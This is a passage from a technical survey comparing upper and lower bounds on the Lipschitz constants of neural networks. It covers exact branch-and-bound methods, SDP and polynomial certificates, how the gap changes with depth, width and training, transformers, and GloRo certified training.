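Jordan and Dimakis list LipSDP as an upper bound but ran LipSDP-Network, the variant whose extra constraints are false. LipSDP-Neuron is valid and omits those constraints, so its bound can't be lower than LipSDP-Network's. It also can't be higher than the layer product. The average error of a valid LipSDP bound on the synthetic networks is therefore between 39% and 997%, so LipSDP may not give the tightest certificate, although it appears to in that comparison.

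CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as random sampling, but on MNIST its estimate was only five percentage points closer to the true constant. On the synthetic networks, its extrapolation overshot the true constant. LipMIP's running time on MNIST had a standard deviation of 70 seconds, about the same as its mean.

### How much of the gap lies on each side

On MNIST, the layer product is about 5.4 times the sampled lower bound. The product is 3.1 times the true constant, which is 1.7 times the lower bound. The same calculation for the other valid certificates gives the following figures, which are approximate because they combine average errors.

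| Networks | Certificate | U/L | Factor above the true constant | Factor below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layer product | 5.4 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | FastLip | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | LipLP | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Synthetic | Layer product | 16.3 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Synthetic | FastLip | 7.3 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Synthetic | LipLP | 6.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 |

With LipLP as the certificate, the tightness ratio on MNIST is 42%. The lower bound found by search is further from the exact value than LipLP's upper bound is, and even a perfect certificate would raise the ratio only to 58%. On the synthetic networks, the certificates account for most of the gap.

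### Norms and regions

The table puts LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product at a disadvantage. All three estimate the Euclidean constant over the whole input space, whereas LipMIP computes the ℓ∞ constant on a limited region. To make the numbers comparable, Jordan and Dimakis multiplied the Euclidean estimates by √n, where n is the input dimension. This factor is 28 on MNIST and 3.2 on the synthetic networks.

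The full factor of 28 is necessary only if the output is equally sensitive to every input. Suppose the steepest gradient depended equally on a quarter of the pixels and not at all on the rest. Its ℓ∞ constant would then be 14 times its Euclidean constant, so multiplying by 28 would give twice the correct value. The layer product's factor of 3.1 on MNIST includes any such overestimate as well as the domain factor, so the layer product's slack as a global Euclidean certificate must be smaller than 3.1.

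LipLP and FastLip work directly in the ℓ∞ norm and can use the region to identify neurons that cannot switch. This probably explains why the order of the methods changes between the two data sets. Far more neurons can switch across the whole unit cube than in a small ball, so LipLP and FastLip lose much of their advantage on the cube. With only 10 inputs, converting the Euclidean methods' bounds to ℓ∞ also loosens them much less.

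The appendix repeats the MNIST comparison for input changes measured in ℓ1, on ℓ1 balls of radius 0.1. LipLP and FastLip were both 43% too high and random sampling was 44% too low, much as before, but LipSDP was 16,147% too high and SeqLip was 16,560% too high. Jordan and Dimakis describe multiplying Euclidean bounds by √n (28 for MNIST) for this norm as well. This is unnecessary because the ℓ1 distance between two points is never smaller than the Euclidean distance, so a Euclidean bound is already valid for ℓ1. Without that factor, the errors would be about 480% for LipSDP and 495% for SeqLip. The layer product's error is only 961%. They must have computed it differently, because a Euclidean layer product with the same scaling could not be lower than LipSDP.

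### Stopping the exact method early

Jordan and Dimakis also tested stopping LipMIP's solver before its bounds meet. On synthetic networks, the full computation took 60 seconds on average and gave a mean constant of 446. Stopping when the solver's remaining gap reached 100% gave 742 after 15 seconds. Stopping at 10% gave 485 but took 51 seconds.

The pattern was stronger on random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The exact constant averaged 1.009 and took 363 seconds to compute. The solver reached an upper bound of 1.94, within a factor of two of the exact constant, in 133 seconds, but it needed 356 seconds to reach 1.10, which is within 10%. LipLP took 0.02 seconds to produce a bound of 5.5.

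### Exact constants during training

Exact values can also show whether a change in an estimate reflects a change in the network. Jordan and Dimakis trained a classifier with two inputs and hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons on 256 synthetic points. They made 1,000 passes through the data and computed the network's exact constant K on the unit square every 25 passes. The absolute errors of the other estimators grew during training, but so did K. An estimator that is always 100% too high has a growing absolute error whenever K grows, so the experiment is better evidence that absolute errors grow during training than that the ratio U/K gets worse.

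They then compared four ways of training the same architecture on the same data:

- with no regularization
- with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights
- with a penalty on the squared weights, commonly called weight decay
- with adversarial training, which replaced each example with a version moved by a step of 0.1 in a direction chosen to increase the loss

The strengths of the two penalties were chosen so that training accuracy didn't suffer. The exact Lipschitz constant rose during training under every scheme. Adversarial training kept it lowest, while weight decay led to a higher constant than no regularization.

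The result for weight decay was surprising. A penalty on squared weights favors small weight matrices, which tends to lower the layer product, but K can rise even while the weights shrink. An experimenter who tracked only the layer product could then mistake an increase in the network's sensitivity for a decrease. The experiment used one data set and one architecture, so it shows only that weight decay can raise K. Adversarial training acts on how the output responds to changes near the training points, which is much closer to what a local Lipschitz constant measures.

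In another experiment with two inputs, widening the hidden layers raised the exact constant only slightly, while the errors of the fast estimators kept growing. Adding hidden layers of 20 neurons had a much larger effect, and the estimated constants rose exponentially with depth.

### Polynomial and SDP bounds against sampled gradients

For networks too large for LipMIP, researchers have compared their certificates with sampled gradients instead. This gives the tightness ratio but doesn't show which of the two bounds is loose. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* and Chen and colleagues both used 50,000 random points for the lower bound and measured input changes in the ℓ∞ norm.

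| Network | Certificate | U | L | Tightness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 300 and 100 hidden neurons, pruned | LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 84.2 | 95% |
| Same | LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 84.2 | 89% |
| Same | SDP | 98.8 | 84.2 | 85% |
| Same | Layer product | 691.5 | 84.2 | 12% |
| Random, 80 inputs, 80 hidden neurons | Chen and colleagues, level 2 | 2.68 | 1.86 | 69% |
| Same | LiPopt, degree 3 | 4.68 | 1.86 | 40% |
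| Random, 40 inputs, 40 and 10 hidden neurons | Chen and colleagues, level 1 | 2.05 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Same | LiPopt, degree 3 | 3.57 | 0.62 | 17% |
| MNIST, 500 hidden neurons | Chen and colleagues, level 2 | 14.56 | 9.69 | 67% |
| Same | Level 1 | 17.85 | 9.69 | 54% |

The pruned MNIST network has the tightest result. Its global constant K for one output lies between 84.2 and 88.3. This 5% gap includes the relaxation slack, the reachability slack and the search shortfall, so all three are small. Because LiPopt's global bound is an upper bound on the formal constant F, F is at most 5% above K in this network, even though the method doesn't rule out unreachable activation patterns.

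This network is unusual, however, because pruning set 95% of its weights to zero without reducing its test accuracy, leaving about 13,000 nonzero weights out of the original 266,000. The zeros also made the degree-4 computation feasible. F might not be as close to K in the unpruned version.

The LiPopt paper compared its method with an SDP bound on random networks with one or two hidden layers, at various widths and levels of sparsity. LiPopt was competitive with the SDP at the lowest usable degree and tighter in every configuration when the degree was raised by one. The paper calculates its relative errors from the sampled lower bound instead of the true constant, so they include the gap between those two values and overstate how loose the certificates are.

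A second, tighter certificate for the same network can show how much of the gap comes from looseness in the first. For a sparser random network with hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, Chen and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.20, a level-1 SDP bound of 0.50 and a degree-4 LiPopt bound of 0.29. The true constant can't exceed 0.29, so the SDP bound is at least 1.7 times the true constant. That leaves a factor of about 1.45 unexplained in the 2.5-fold gap between the SDP bound and the lower bound.

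The MNIST network with 500 hidden neurons has no pruned weights, but it was not trained in the standard way either. It comes from earlier work by Raghunathan and colleagues, who used an SDP bound as a regularizer. The level-2 computation took 3.4 hours for the global constant and 5.7 hours for a local constant on a ball of radius 0.1. The local bound was 12.70, against a sampled value of 8.20. The sampled value was therefore 65% of the bound, almost the same ratio as for the global constant, because the smaller region lowered both by similar proportions.

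Chen and colleagues also measured how much a tighter bound helps with certification. They trained a network with 80 hidden neurons to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. With each method, they computed a single bound for a large cube and used it to try to certify a million random points. The level-2 bound certified 37% of the points against changes of 0.05 in every coordinate. The degree-3 LiPopt bound certified none at 0.05 and 38% at 0.02. The certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound, so these nearly equal shares at 0.05 and 0.02 mean that the LiPopt bound was about 2.5 times as large. For the 500-neuron MNIST network, level-2 bounds certified 67.6% of the test images against changes of 0.1 per pixel.

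### Exact Euclidean constants by branch and bound

LipMIP can't compute Euclidean constants, so it can't test LipSDP or the layer product in the norm they were designed for. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, removed this restriction with a method that works for any ℓp norm, on a region or over the whole input space. It divides the inputs into pieces and bounds the constant on each one:

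1. Find which neurons are certain to be on or off throughout the piece. The slopes of the undecided neurons may be anything from 0 to 1.
2. Use interval arithmetic to limit the absolute value of each entry of the Jacobian. The norm of the matrix of these limits is an upper bound for the piece.
3. Choose a piece to refine and cut it in two where the input to an undecided neuron is zero. The neuron is then on in one part and off in the other.
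4. When a piece has no undecided neurons, the network is linear there, and its Jacobian norm is exact.

The dead-zone network, ReLU(x−1) − ReLU(−x−1), needs only one cut. Before the cut, both neurons are undecided and the bound is 2. The cut is at x = 1. Above it, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the slope is exactly 1. Below it, the first neuron is off, so the slope is at most 1 whether or not the second is on. The upper and lower bounds are now both 1.

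*ExLipBaB* extends the method to other piecewise linear activations, including MaxMin, which sorts each pair of numbers. As a check, the paper runs the new algorithm on four ReLU networks, and the constants match those reported by Bhowmick and colleagues to more than ten decimal places. The paper also compares exact global Euclidean constants with the LipSDP and layer-product bounds on networks trained on small tabular datasets. All three use the same norm and region, so the ratio U/K measures only certificate slack.

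| Data, hidden layers | Activation | Layer product | LipSDP-Neuron | Exact constant | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | ReLU | 14.27 | not reported | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Abalone, 16 and 16 | MaxMin | 10.41 | 8.83 | 4.49 | 6 minutes |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | ReLU | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Wine, 12 and 12 | MaxMin | 3.78 | 2.87 | 2.79 | 2.4 seconds |
| Wine, 24 and 24 | MaxMin | 6.10 | 4.70 | 4.23 | 6 minutes |
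| Bike sharing, 20, 16 and 8 | ReLU | 30,848 | did not converge | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

The layer product was between 1.3 and 3.4 times too high. LipSDP-Neuron was within 11% of the exact constant on all three wine networks, but almost twice too high on the abalone network with MaxMin. (The highest ratio for the layer product is slightly doubtful. *ExLipBaB* lists the same value, 5.86, for a ReLU network with twice as many neurons per layer, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.)

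The exact values also show that LipSDP-Network fails on some trained networks. It returned 1.30 for the small ReLU wine network, 25% below the true constant, and 5,895 for the bike-sharing network, 45% below. It returned 11.22 for the ReLU abalone network, which is almost exactly right, but a user without the exact answer could not tell which of the three results to trust.

The exact constants also show how close the grid searches in *ExLipBaB* came to the true maximum. For the ReLU wine network with 12 neurons per layer, the lower bound of 1.677 is only 4% below the true constant. For the MaxMin network with 24 neurons per layer, the search reached 1.629, which is 61% below. Dividing these lower bounds by the LipSDP-Neuron bounds gives tightness ratios of 91% and 35%, respectively. The LipSDP-Neuron bounds are almost equally tight, at 6% and 11% above the exact constants. Nearly all of the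 difference between the ratios therefore comes from the search, although both networks have the same 11 inputs and the grids had the same number of points.

For the larger MaxMin network, the paper gives exact constants on cubes of different sizes centered at the origin.

| Range of each input | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 3.32 | 5 seconds |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 seconds |
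| −0.4 to 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 seconds |
| −1 to 1 | 4.23 | 365 seconds |
| Unlimited | 4.23 | 377 seconds |

The domain factor K/K_R for the smallest cube is therefore 1.27. A global certificate applied to that cube would be at least 27% too high, even if it equalled the exact global constant. The table also shows that the grid search missed a slope of 3.32 very close to the origin, twice the largest slope it found.

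In another experiment, the author trained 20 ReLU networks to compute the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Their exact constants averaged 1.15 and their layer products averaged 3.12. With GroupSort, the family of sorting activations that includes MaxMin, the averages were 1.01 and 1.62.

### The largest networks with exact answers

Exact computation over the whole input space in the Euclidean norm is currently feasible for networks with up to a few dozen hidden neurons. It took almost 11 hours on a desktop computer for the ReLU bike-sharing network, which had 44 hidden neurons, and had not finished after 12 hours for a ReLU network with 48, trained on the wine data. The number of neurons is only a rough guide to running time. The computation took six minutes for the MaxMin wine network, which also had 48 hidden neurons, but was still running after 24 hours for a MaxMin bike-sharing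 network with 44. *ExLipBaB* suggests that the complexity of the data matters more than the size of the network, because complicated data lead to more linear pieces.

Exact computation can handle somewhat larger networks when the input region is small. LipMIP needed about a minute for the MNIST networks with 60 hidden neurons, despite their 784 inputs. Jordan and Dimakis also used it on networks with 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 neurons and 100 classes. Comparing one class with every other class on a ball of radius 0.1 took 98 seconds on average. Networks with 20 hidden neurons were small enough that they could run LipMIP on 5,000 random ones to see how the exact constants were distributed.

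Other exact methods start from the same division into linear pieces. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) refines pieces only where necessary and combines exact values on the finished pieces with relaxed bounds on the rest, so, like LipMIP, it has valid upper and lower bounds at any time. Kuang and colleagues cite a 2024 method that reformulates the problem as a mixed-integer program with quadratic constraints, and they classify a 2025 branch-and-bound method by Shi and colleagues as exact. A 2022 method by Shi and colleagues gives up exactness to handle larger networks, and *ExLipBaB* classifies it as a scalable approximation.

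The exact Lipschitz constant is still impractical to compute for most convolutional networks. *ExLipBaB* predicts that branch and bound will work only for the smallest of them unless future algorithms use their sparse connections.

Building a network whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance avoids the size limit. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does this with ReLU networks that approximate x² by repeatedly applying a simple piecewise linear function. One of the paper's upper bounds was exact when that function was written as a network in one way, but when it was written in another way, the same bound grew linearly and all the others grew exponentially.

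## Ordinary networks as depth, width and training time grow

Exact methods work only on networks with up to a few dozen hidden neurons. For larger networks K is unknown, so U/L doesn't show how much U overestimates K and how much L underestimates it. Comparing a certificate with a tighter one for the same region can still show that part of the gap comes from the looser certificate.

### Medium-sized classifiers

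In *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, Bose (2022) compared upper bounds for ordinarily trained classifiers with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over pairs of test images. The fully connected network reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST, and the convolutional one reached 54% on CIFAR-10. Each kind of network was used in two experiments, probably with separately trained copies, because the layer products differ between the experiments.

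| Network | Layer product | SDP bound | Largest ratio over image pairs | Tightness ratio, best certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first experiment | 2,041.6 | 800.5 | 18.91 | 2.4% |
| Fully connected, second experiment | 997.5 | 406.7 | 27.93 | 6.9% |
| Convolutional, first experiment | 733.2 | not reported | 2.25 | 0.3% |
| Convolutional, second experiment | 727.1 | not reported | 19.28 | 2.7% |

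Bose calls the last of these quantities the actual Lipschitz constant and concludes that even the SDP bound is 20 to 50 times too high. But it is only a weak lower bound, because Bose did not search for inputs where the network is steep. On Khromov and Singh's small MNIST1D network, the lower bound from Jacobians at the data points was 2.2 times the one from pairs of data points. The two convolutional networks have almost the same layer product, yet their lower bounds differ by a factor of 8.6. The choice of image pairs may explain much of that difference.

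The second experiment divided the test images into batches and took the largest ratio within each batch. On MNIST, these maxima averaged 15.24 for batches of 50 images and 27.59 for batches of 5,000, close to the overall maximum of 27.93. The averages had to approach the maximum over the test set, because the set has only 10,000 images and a batch of 5,000 contains a quarter of all possible pairs. Bose interprets the result as convergence to the true constant, but the test-set maximum could be far below K.

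The comparison between the two upper bounds is firmer. For the first fully connected network, the layer product is 2.55 times the SDP bound, so at least a factor of 2.55 in the gap is certificate slack, provided the SDP bound comes from a valid version of LipSDP. Bose doesn't say which version it was. The remaining factor of 42 could be further certificate slack, a domain factor or search shortfall.

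### ResNet50

The gap of about 40 orders of magnitude comes from three copies of ResNet50 that Khromov and Singh trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. The layer product was already about 10^27 before training.

No single layer has to be extreme for this to happen. Fifty factors of 3.5 multiply to about 10^27, and a gap of 10^40 over 50 layers corresponds to an average factor of only 6.3 per layer. That factor would be a nuisance in a one-layer network, but multiplied across 50 layers it makes the bound useless.

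Some of the looseness for ResNet50 arises because the product bounds convolution and batch normalization separately. Batch normalization rescales each feature by its own factor, which is fixed once training ends. Khromov and Singh bound this step by the largest of these factors and multiply the result by the norm of the neighboring convolution. Suppose a convolution multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1, and batch normalization then multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together the two steps change nothing and have norm 1, but the product of their norms is 100. This situation arises naturally because batch normalization divides each feature by its typical spread, so features that the convolution made small get large factors. Merging each convolution with the normalization that follows it would give a valid bound that is never higher than the product of their separate bounds.

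The rule for residual blocks is also loose. If a block adds g(x) = −x to its input x, it outputs zero everywhere, but its bound is 2. The calculation also assigns a constant of 1 to max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. That is too low for ResNet50 because its pooling windows overlap. One value can be the maximum in four windows, so the true constant can be 2. This error is negligible next to 40 orders of magnitude, but it means the result is not strictly a certified bound.

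Working out how much of the gap is certificate slack and how much is the domain factor takes more information about K. If a better certificate gave 10^10, everything above that would be slack. If some input, however unlike a photograph, had a Jacobian norm of 10^10, then K would be at least that large and the photographs would be a poor guide to it. Khromov and Singh report neither a better certificate nor such an input, and they leave the comparison with tighter upper bounds to future work, so most of the 40 orders of magnitude has not been attributed to either source.

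### How much of the product is provably slack

For fully connected networks, better certificates do exist at considerable depth. Xu and Sivaranjani generated random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, rescaled so that the norm of every weight matrix was between 0.8 and 2.5. They computed bounds for every combination of five depths and four widths. These are the global bounds for the networks with 40 neurons per hidden layer, with the ratios worked out from them:

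| Layers | Layer product | LipSDP-Neuron | Product / LipSDP | Ratio per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 3.77 | 6.4 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 1.95 | 42 | 1.45 |
| 15 | 1,209 | 3.91 | 309 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 5,187 | 3.19 | 1,625 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 24,404 | 2.11 | 11,550 | 1.45 |

The last column is the nth root of the ratio for n layers. It hardly changes, so the advantage of LipSDP grows exponentially with depth. Since LipSDP is a valid global upper bound, the product bound is too large by at least this ratio. The true slack may be larger, because LipSDP can also be above K.

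Width mattered much less. For 20-layer networks, the ratio was about 2,500 with 10 neurons per layer, 2,300 with 20, 1,600 with 40 and 1,700 with 60.

A second set of networks had 30 to 70 layers and used ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At this size Xu and Sivaranjani cut the networks into ten-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' LipSDP bounds. For the 60-neuron networks they also ran GLipSDP without cutting. This method, by Pauli and colleagues, had matched LipSDP-Neuron to three decimals on all the small networks. At 30 layers the bound was 1.29 with cuts and 0.58 without. At 70 layers it was 1,760 with cuts and 201 without. At all five depths, each cut loosened the bound by an average factor of between 1.44 and 1.49. That is almost the same as the layer product's loss per layer in the smaller networks, which makes sense because the layer product is the bound from cutting between every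 pair of adjacent layers.

Fazlyab and colleagues used the same technique on a random network of 100 layers, with six layers per piece and so about 16 cuts. If each cut loosened the bound by a factor of 1.45 there too, the total loosening would be a factor of about 400, which is large but far smaller than the loosening from cutting at every layer. Their experiment shows that the method can produce a certificate at this depth, but it doesn't show that the certificate is tight.

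At a factor of 1.45 per layer, 50 layers would account for about 8 of ResNet50's 40 orders of magnitude. There is no strong reason to expect the factor to carry over from small random networks to a trained convolutional one with normalization and skip connections. Still, the estimate gives an idea of how far U could remain from L even after an exponential improvement on the product.

### Bounds reported relative to the product

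Xu and Sivaranjani plot their results as fractions of the layer product. On this scale LipSDP's bound for the 25-layer network above is 0.00009, which shows that the product is extremely loose but not how tight LipSDP is. The network's true constant could be 2, in which case LipSDP is nearly exact, or 0.002, in which case LipSDP is a thousand times too high. Both can happen, since LipSDP is exact for a chain of absolute-value networks and infinitely loose for a layer of neurons that cancel. Distinguishing such cases requires a lower bound, which the depth and width grids don't include.

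Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on MNIST to more than 97% accuracy. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip, a method by Combettes and Pesquet whose computing time grows exponentially with depth. The LipSDP-Neuron bounds were also close to a lower value, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, and Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that the true constants are close to it too. But that norm is a lower bound on F, not on K, so the reachability slack of these networks remains unknown.

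### Deep networks on small regions

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, bounds the Lipschitz constant on a ball of inputs. In one experiment they shrank the ball around a fixed point and compared the bound with the Jacobian norm at the center, which is a lower bound on the constant for every ball. The networks had 128 neurons per layer, random weights and leaky ReLU activations with slope 0.01 for negative inputs. The table gives the bounds from the most accurate version of the method.

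| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 1.8 × 10^6 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.4 × 10^5 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 8.5 × 10^4 | 9.3 × 10^11 |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 2.9 × 10^−5 |
| 1/125 | 0.30 | 0.0021 | 1.1 × 10^−5 |
| 1/625 | 0.235 | 0.0022 | 6.3 × 10^−6 |
| 1/3,125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10^−6 |
| Jacobian norm at the center | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 6.3 × 10^−6 |
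| Layer product (global) | 67 | 3.1 × 10^10 | 4.3 × 10^21 |

For the smallest balls, the upper and lower bounds meet even with 60 layers. A leaky ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches, so once the ball is small enough for the method to determine every neuron's slope, the method only has to compute the norm of a single matrix.

The 60-layer network's layer product is 27 orders of magnitude above the Jacobian norm at the center of the radius-1/25 ball, a gap similar to ResNet50's. The local certificate proves that the Lipschitz constant on this ball is at most 4.6 times that norm. Search shortfall within the ball is therefore negligible, and nearly all of the gap is certificate slack and domain factor. The experiment can't separate these two, because a local certificate doesn't bound how steep the network is outside its ball.

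The bound for the 60-layer network grows by more than 16 orders of magnitude as the radius increases from 1/25 to 1/5. This is probably because the method uses its bounds for early layers to determine which later neurons can switch. If the early bounds are small, the later slopes stay fixed and the bounds stay small, but larger early bounds leave more neurons undecided, which raises the next bound further. It is unclear whether the network itself also becomes steeper, because the only lower bound comes from the center.

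The same all-or-nothing pattern appears on the ELU networks with 30 to 70 layers, where the ball had radius 1. With 100 neurons per layer, the local bound was 0.00005 at 40 layers but 1,902 at 50. Xu and Sivaranjani call the 40-layer bound more than 10^7 times tighter than that of the split version of LipSDP (their tabulated values give 8.6 million). But LipSDP's bound of 443 covers every possible input, not just that ball. The network may be very flat in the ball, so the factor reflects the smaller region as well as the better method.

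### Depth before and after training

Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons on MNIST1D, four copies of each. From two hidden layers onwards, both the upper bound (the layer product) and the lower bound (the largest Jacobian norm at the training points) grew with depth, with fitted power-law exponents of 3.33 and 2.03. By these fits, going from two to five hidden layers multiplied the upper bound by about 21 and the lower bound by about 6.4, which increased the ratio between them by a factor of 3.3.

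Before training, the product for the same networks rose by about a third over the same range of depths (exponent 0.30), while the lower bound fell to a tenth of its value (exponent −2.52), so the gap widened by a factor of 13. Depth thus made the networks flatter at the data before training but steeper after it, and the gap widened less with depth in the trained networks.

These fits cover only four depths. Between two and five hidden layers, growth by a factor of 1.5 per layer would widen the gap by almost the same amount as the fitted power law, so the experiment can't distinguish a power law from the exponential growth seen in deeper networks.

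### Training time

Both bounds also grow during training. Khromov and Singh fitted power laws to the later part of several training runs, and the fitted exponents give the change in U/L when training runs 50% longer.

| Network and data | Exponent of U | Exponent of L | Change in U/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, cross-entropy loss | 0.59 | 0.46 | 5% wider |
| Fully connected, MNIST1D, squared-error loss | 0.80 | 0.62 | 8% wider |
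| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 3% narrower |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 | 16 times wider |

For ResNet50, this corresponds to the last 30 epochs, from 60 to 90. The product grew about twentyfold in that time, while the lower bound grew by only about 22%. A 6% increase in each of 50 factors is enough to make the product grow that much.

In shallow networks, the gap can even narrow during training. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 256 or 65,536 neurons on MNIST1D. At width 256, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold, so U/L rose by only 5%. The difference between the bounds did grow rapidly, and Khromov and Singh describe them as rapidly drifting apart. At width 65,536, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold, so U/L fell to a quarter of its initial value.

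They also offer a theoretical explanation for the growth, but it gives only an upper limit, which doesn't explain why the growth happens. If the gradients of the loss are bounded, the weights can move only so far in T steps. This limits the change in output between any two inputs, divided by the diameter of the input region, and the limit rises in proportion to T. It isn't a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because two inputs much closer together than the diameter could have a higher ratio of output change to distance.

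Training with Adam gave much higher bounds than plain gradient descent, even when both runs had converged. Increasing the training set from 100 to 4,000 examples raised both the upper and lower bounds, and the fitted exponents imply that U/L grew by a factor of 1.8. On a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay lowered the attained lower bound. In Jordan and Dimakis's exact measurements on a toy problem, weight decay was associated with a higher Lipschitz constant, so its effect evidently depends on the setting.

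### Width

The narrowing at width 65,536 fits what is known about random networks. The layer product of a random network with one hidden layer grows roughly as the square root of the width, while K does not, so a very wide network starts training with a large gap. Training then raises the slopes at the data by a larger factor than it raises the norms of the weight matrices, which are already large.

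Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks with 5 to 60 channels in their first layer on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad categories as labels. The upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it. At this threshold, which lies between 11 and 12 channels, the network has about as many parameters as there are training images (50,000). The test loss followed the same pattern, known as double descent.

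Their explanation is that a network at the threshold has barely enough parameters to fit every image and must bend sharply to do so. A larger network can fit the same images in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find a smoother one. On CIFAR-10, where the threshold is in the same place, single training runs gave these lower bounds:

| Channels | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
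| Largest Jacobian norm | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

Doubling the width from 10 to 20 channels lowered the steepest measured slope by a factor of 4.4, and the layer product also fell. A network with more parameters is therefore not necessarily more sensitive.

For fully connected networks on MNIST1D, however, Khromov and Singh note that the product was increasing again at the largest widths. They suggest a link to a further peak in the test loss that some theories predict. The product's square-root growth, which comes from the random starting weights, may be a simpler explanation and would have no bearing on K.

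### Networks trained for robustness

Fazlyab and colleagues tested two training methods that aim at robustness without using a Lipschitz bound, both on MNIST networks with one hidden layer. The first, PGD training, is a form of adversarial training. The second, by Kolter and Wong, minimizes a provable limit on the loss under perturbation, which it computes with a linear program. Both methods gave lower LipSDP bounds than standard training. As the perturbations used in training grew, the bound and the accuracy both fell.

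A lower U would prove that K fell only if the robust network's upper bound were below the standard network's lower bound, and the comparison doesn't include valid lower bounds. A real decrease is still likely, because Jordan and Dimakis's exact values were lowest under adversarial training.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared a standard MNIST network with one trained to have small Jacobians at the training images. Both had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 98% accuracy. Attacks of Euclidean size 0.5 made the standard network fail on 9.65% of test images and the regularized one on 4.25%. The ratio between the two networks' local Lipschitz bounds, computed at 20 test points, was larger for smaller balls. At radius 0.5, the bounds were 78.7 for the standard network and 60.0 for the regularized one, a factor of 1.3. At radius 1/256, they averaged 17.5 and 7.4, a factor of 2.4. The penalty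 acts on slopes at the data, and much of its effect does not show in the bounds for large balls.

For the regularized network, the bounds gave an average certified radius of 0.0122, which is 6.1 times the 0.0020 obtained from the layer product of 236.4. Most of this improvement needed no local information. At radius 0.5, all 20 points had the same bound to several decimals, which suggests that the method had fixed hardly any slopes, yet that bound was already 3.9 times lower than the product. The smaller balls contributed the remaining factor of 1.6.

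### Transformers

For transformers, Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds, because the attention layer, which combines information from different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved this in 2020. Khromov and Singh evaluated Jacobians of a vision transformer with 12 blocks at 50,000 ImageNet images, and trained smaller vision transformers of various widths on CIFAR-10.

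A small example shows why. In standard dot-product attention, each token (a vector that represents one piece of the input) is replaced by a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of dot products between tokens. Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, a and −a, and leave out the learned matrices. The new value of the first token is

$$y(t)=\frac{t\,e^{t^2}+a\,e^{ta}-a\,e^{-ta}}{e^{t^2}+e^{ta}+e^{-ta}}$$

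Its slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2a²)/3. This is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all values of a. If the tokens are confined to a bounded region, the constant is finite, but it grows at least as fast as the square of the region's size.

Pixel values are bounded, so a vision transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on actual images. Most transformers also normalize each token before attention by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the inputs to attention bounded even when the original inputs are not. A certificate of useful size is still hard to find, because normalization is very steep for a token whose entries are almost equal. Software usually adds a small constant such as 10^−5 to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the slope can then reach 1/√(10^−5), or about 316. A transformer with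 12 blocks and two normalizations per block has 24 such factors, and their product is about 10^60. A useful upper bound would have to prove that tokens from real images stay away from this steep region, and also limit how large the attention slopes become for those tokens. Without such a bound, there is no tightness ratio to compute from the Jacobian norms of these vision transformers.

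## Training that penalizes the bound

Standard training does not push a network's layer product down, because the product is not part of the loss. A researcher can add it to the loss as a penalty. If training then lowers the product by more than it lowers the true constant K, the certificate that takes the least compute may end up nearly tight. But the penalty may also steer training away from useful functions only because the product overstates how steep they are.

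### An extra output for uncertified inputs

In GloRo, Leino and colleagues add one output to the classifier. Let j be the class with the highest score at the input x, and let Uᵢⱼ be an upper bound on how fast the lead of class j over class i can change. For a chosen radius ε, the extra score is

$$y_\perp(x)=\max_{i\neq j}\big(y_i(x)+\varepsilon\,U_{ij}\big)$$

If class j's score is still higher than the extra score, its lead over every other class i is larger than εUᵢⱼ, and the bound certifies the prediction. If the extra score is the highest, the network does not classify the input. Suppose the two leading scores are 5 and 3 and ε is 0.5. With U = 2 the extra score is 4 and the prediction is certified, but with U = 5 it is 5.5 and the network does not classify the input.

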